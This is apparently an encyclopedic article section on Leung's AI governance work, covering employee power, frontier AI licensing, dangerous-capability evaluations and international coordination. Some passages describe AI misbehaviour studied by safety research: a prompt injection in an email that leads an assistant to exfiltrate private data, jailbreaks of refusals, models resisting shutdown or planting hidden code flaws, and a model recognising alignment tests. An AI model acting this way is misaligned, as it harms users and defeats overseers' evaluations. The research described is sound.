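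OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees could have in November 2023, the month after Leung left the company. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. This was probably the most successful staff revolt in the industry's history, and it counts against the view that employee power has simply declined. But the staff were on the same side as the chief executive and the main investor, whereas the Maven protesters had been trying to stop something their managers wanted.

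Protests like the one over Maven have had less success since. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, but the Pentagon went ahead with its designation. Anthropic's leadership made the decision to refuse. Its employees may well have influenced that decision, but nobody had to force it on management the way Google's staff did in 2018.

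The forecast of legal restrictions has a clearer record. Leung named visa limits and "deemed export" controls, which treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as sending it abroad. The June 2026 order applied this kind of control to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered them wherever they were. The restriction was severe, but the government exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted the whole order four days later.

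Leung also expected voluntary schemes for reviewing research before publication, like the one the NSA once ran for cryptography papers. The nearest equivalent is an executive order of 2 June 2026 that invites developers to submit their most advanced models for government vetting before release. It applies to products rather than research, which fits Leung's wider view that the state would come to worry about firms instead of researchers.

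The prediction looks right for academics. Companies train the most capable models, and no university can afford to compete. It was only partly right for company employees, who lost most of the arguments about military work but won the largest fight over who should run a company. The model was more useful here than for the other two predictions because it contradicted the headlines of the time, although the failures at Amazon and Microsoft were already visible in 2018.

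### The exceptions Leung allowed for

Leung describes the predictions as "conservative by design". They extend past trends and so don't account for exceptional events, and Leung names three that could prove them wrong. AI firms might gain unprecedented power because of the wealth one company could get from sufficiently advanced AI. Rivalry with China might let the state direct its industry far more successfully than predicted. Researchers might also become a coordinated political force.

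These caveats are sensible, but they make the forecast hard to prove wrong. The first exception is roughly the opposite of the first prediction, and the third exception is the opposite of the third prediction. Leung attaches no dates or probabilities to any of them, so a reader in 2026 could count almost any outcome as part of the trend or as an exception to it.

The unprecedented corporate power that the thesis considered possible had not emerged by December 2026, at least in relations with Washington. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening. The exception about rivalry with China seems closer to what happened, though "coordinated" seems too strong for a government that blacklisted a leading AI company in March and negotiated joint security work with it in June.

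In the conclusion Leung also lists what the model leaves out, including civil society and relations between states. Leaving out relations between states has mattered a great deal. All three actors in the model are domestic, and its conflicts over proliferation concern American technology leaving the country. It doesn't account for a foreign competitor whose AI models American companies download because they are cheap and good enough.

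## Company leadership, frontier rules and international coordination

The thesis was about who would control AI. In talks and papers, Leung also discussed who should coordinate its development, and between 2018 and 2024 the answer moved from companies towards governments.

### Why companies should lead

Leung argued for company leadership in a talk at an Effective Altruism Global conference in 2018, transcribed as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). Leung treated AI governance as a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each has reasons not to. Solving it takes rules, shared measurements, commitments and a way to check that people keep them.

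Leung accepted the usual arguments for governments. They have the best claim to legitimacy, only they can pass laws, and providing public goods is their job. But Leung thought they were badly equipped for the early stages. AI changes faster than legislation and crosses borders, and few officials know enough to judge where it is heading. Such governments tend either to restrict AI early out of fear or to act too late. AI labs, by contrast, learn of advances as they happen and already hire and sell around the world.

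Leung argued that the pursuit of profit could make companies willing to act well, even if they were not kind. Clumsy regulation is expensive, as biotechnology firms had found, so a company can save money by dealing with a problem before legislators do. Customers and employees can punish bad behaviour. Companies also need working markets and stable societies, so even a selfish company has a reason to avoid catastrophe.

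Company practices had become government policy or national standards before. American DNA synthesis companies began screening orders for customers who might misuse the material, and the government made such screening its policy a couple of years later. IBM and RSA Security put strong encryption into early products, and much of it became the American standard.

Both precedents are weaker than they look. RSA reportedly took NSA money to weaken its own products, and in 2026 California's legislature still thought it necessary to pass a bill requiring gene-synthesis companies to screen. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed that bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

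A deeper problem with the argument about incentives is that a threat of regulation influences companies only if they expect governments to carry it out, and Leung had just argued that governments were bad at this. The point about stable societies also raises the collective action problem again, since every company benefits from avoiding a catastrophe but only the cautious ones make sacrifices to prevent it. In a later comment on the talk, an Effective Altruism Forum user accepted that companies have some incentives to behave well but doubted that these outweigh the others. The user preferred to consider each area separately, suggesting that companies might be the best at developing technical standards but not at working out what to do about antitrust law.

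The audience pressed Leung on accountability. One person asked why companies that had not fixed biased algorithms should be trusted with larger questions. Leung suggested that public pressure over bias had been too weak, partly because people disagreed about how to measure fairness. Another pointed out that AI labs are not democratic. Leung replied that it might be worth giving up some democratic control for speed and better-designed rules, and that only a handful of labs really mattered. She called the question of what the public could do if one of them went wrong "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve".

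So the conclusion was narrower than the title. Leung wanted companies to go first, with governments to legislate and independent groups to monitor compliance.

### States win in the end

The emphasis soon changed. The abstract of a February 2019 talk in Cambridge, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, names the biggest governments alongside the biggest technology firms as the most likely developers of advanced AI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast that July, Leung said that companies governing themselves would not be enough and that governments would have to turn some voluntary practices into law. Leung thought it was too early for specific policies, and that governments should first build working relationships with companies and researchers, or they would regulate in a hurry after an accident. In the TEDx talk that November, Leung called for more robust governance and discussed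 how governments and private firms produce general purpose technologies together.

In January 2021 Leung discussed the thesis with Matt Clifford, a British investor, in a podcast episode called *What does history tell us about the future of AI?* Clifford's newsletter, *TiB 149*, sums up one lesson as "States win in the end". Leung's forecast that researchers would lose influence made Clifford rethink his belief that elite researchers' ethics were shaping the behaviour of big companies. They also discussed the European Union's role in regulating AI.

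The histories in the thesis don't fully support the slogan, since the American government lost the fight over encryption exports. The slogan is compatible with the 2018 talk, which covered only the early stages. But if states eventually take over, and early institutions are as hard to remove as Leung believed, companies would write the first rules and everybody would then have to live with them, which makes the lack of an answer on accountability matter more.

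### At OpenAI

Leung's remit at OpenAI, from about 2021, covered safety standards, regulation and international cooperation. Little of the internal work is public, so it is hard to know which of the company's positions Leung shaped.

Two of those positions date from May 2023. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A week later, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leung's name is on neither statement but is on two papers from the same year, which GovAI features on Leung's profile page. Both papers had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and independent institutes.

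### Rules for frontier models

The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), proposed a way to regulate "frontier AI models", which it defines as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Leung was one of 24 authors and among the three credited with a leading part in the writing and research. The paper states that its authors do not all endorse every claim.

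The word "could" matters in the definition because the rules would have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model in use in 2023 was dangerous enough to qualify, but they advised regulators to assume the next generation might be. They suggested 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a rough threshold, which was perhaps more than any developer had yet used.

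They identified three problems that ordinary product rules would miss:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release. Simply telling a model to reason step by step turned out to make it much better at some problems.
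- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out its owner's private data.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is cheap. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model that February, and within a week people had posted the weights online.

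These problems are worse in combination than any one of them alone. If people discover a dangerous ability only after the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model. Thieves can also take a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for training as well as for release.

They proposed three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would register and report on their work, with audits and whistleblower protection, to keep regulators informed. Governments would make sure developers followed the standards, since voluntary certification would probably not be enough.

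Enforcement could mean fines from a supervisory authority. It could also mean requiring a licence to release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug, and possibly another to train a model. Precedents for controlling development are rarer, but the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

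Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people could control it, and outside experts would check the work. The results would determine how the model could be released. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions, and one whose risks remained uncertain would need careful monitoring, perhaps for a year. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer might verify customers' identities and block certain applications. The developer should not release a model whose severe risks it could not control, and should consider deleting the model. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment every few months.

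### Who gains from licensing

An obvious objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that can afford a licence. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper and replied to it in July 2023 with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer. He concluded that strict rules on development would restrict who may have such a model. The few organisations with full access would gain power over everyone else, and the rules would do the most damage to open models, which anybody can download and study. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses.

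Anderljung and colleagues listed centralisation of power and capture by industry among the dangers of their own plan. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. They called open models a potential public good, but thought it prudent to hold back the most dangerous capabilities until developers could show that release was safe. They compared this to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

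That comparison is less helpful than it seems. Secrecy about a software flaw ends when the flaw is fixed, but it is unclear what would end secrecy about a model, and a licensed company would have a commercial reason to prolong it. The suggested remedies also depend on competition authorities and lawmakers acting against companies they rely on for expertise. Several of the authors worked for such companies, so the paper's warning about capture also applies to the paper itself.

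Howard's alternative also has a weakness, because criminals and hostile governments do not obey rules on use. The case for licensing depends mainly on whether restricting a capability gives defenders enough time to prepare. Licensing concentrates power for little benefit if others reproduce the capability within months, but the delay could be very valuable if it lasts for years. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether future models would help attackers more than defenders.

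### Testing for extreme risks

All of this depends on identifying which models are dangerous. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had described how tests might do this in their May paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Leung was one of its 21 authors and had helped organise a workshop on the subject in February.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model has abilities that would enable severe harm, such as deceiving people or attacking computer systems. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, such as by resisting shutdown. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued goals of its own.

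Suppose a company plans to train a large coding model. It first tests a smaller one, which finds flaws in software but rarely exploits them. The company forecasts that the larger model will be better at this, and schedules tests during training. Halfway through, the new model breaks into a practice network without help. The company pauses training to find out why. It could then change the training data or methods, or settle for a smaller model.

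If the company continues, it needs to evaluate the model's alignment before release. Testers might give the model a chance to slip a hidden flaw into a customer's code while it appears that nobody is checking. Even if the model passes, people could still misuse its ability to break into networks. The company brings in outside auditors, releases the model to a few trusted security teams, and widens access only as evidence of safety grows. It also isolates the model from other systems, requires two people to approve changes, and tells regulators that the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the company later connects the model to new tools, it tests the model again.

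Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a similar way. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was an example of the deployment safety problem.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged the limits of testing. Testers cannot think of every way a model could cause disaster, and a good result can create false confidence. Companies might train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Sharing results could also push a company that was falling behind to cut corners on safety.

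The most awkward possibility was that a model might recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. By December 2026 this was a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended studying models' internal workings as well as their behaviour, partly for this reason.

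### What became of the proposals

Governments adopted much of the programme, though many people were making similar proposals and the papers' own influence is hard to isolate. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues mentioned. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists features the three laws share, including documented safety frameworks, published risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. These correspond to the papers' proposals on standards and reporting, though California's law does not require a licence.

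The European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI matched its procedures to the code and the Californian law in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, along with security and advice from outside experts. The 2023 papers covered much of the same ground.

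OpenAI then asked for federal rules. In June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed building a national framework on the state laws and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reports. He also said that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had declined to endorse.

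Lehane's proposal partly answers Howard's charge. The rules would apply only to the handful of well-resourced labs with the most capable systems, not to start-ups or open models well behind the frontier. That protects developers for as long as they are small. The hard case is an open model that reaches the frontier, and it is less clear what would happen then.

The idea of licensing returned in Congress. According to Transformer, each of the three main bills and drafts in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the 2023 idea because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

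A year after moving to government, Leung had taken a firmer view of who should judge a model's safety, saying in a TIME profile (2024) that a "public interest body" outside the organisations that build the models should decide. In 2018, Leung had been willing to give up some democratic control in exchange for the labs' speed and expertise. A government institute with its own technical staff makes that exchange less necessary, provided that companies let it test their models.

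### Coordination between countries

Leung's early comments on international coordination were mostly about what to avoid. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leung objected to the common claim that the United States and China are in a race, partly because believing this encourages people to take risks. Leung was also not sure that researchers should join every UN discussion, saying these discussions offered "a lot of noise and very little signal".

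The 2023 paper was more specific. Anderljung and colleagues wanted countries such as the United States and Britain to regulate first and then build an international regime with allies. The regime might set common standards, or ease trade in AI products for countries that met them. Leading countries could also subsidise access to AI for poorer ones in return for help against proliferation, as some have done with nuclear technology.

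One worry was that companies would move to wherever the rules were weakest. The suggested answer was to regulate the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. Companies want access to large markets, which is why some already follow Californian or European rules elsewhere. This approach works well when a company sells a service, but much less well when people can download a model from abroad, as American companies have been doing with Chinese models.

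The paper says little about rivals. It refers to "allies and partners" and counts hostile governments among those who should not get dangerous models. OpenAI has since gone further. In May 2026 Lehane suggested a global body that could include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), which compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company also called for compatible national rules and trusted ways to share findings about risks. By September Lehane wanted international agreement on when developers should slow down or stop.

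These are OpenAI's positions from nearly three years after Leung left, and they go further than the 2023 paper did. Allies can agree on test methods and incident reports among themselves, but a limit on how fast AI advances would not last long if China did not join.
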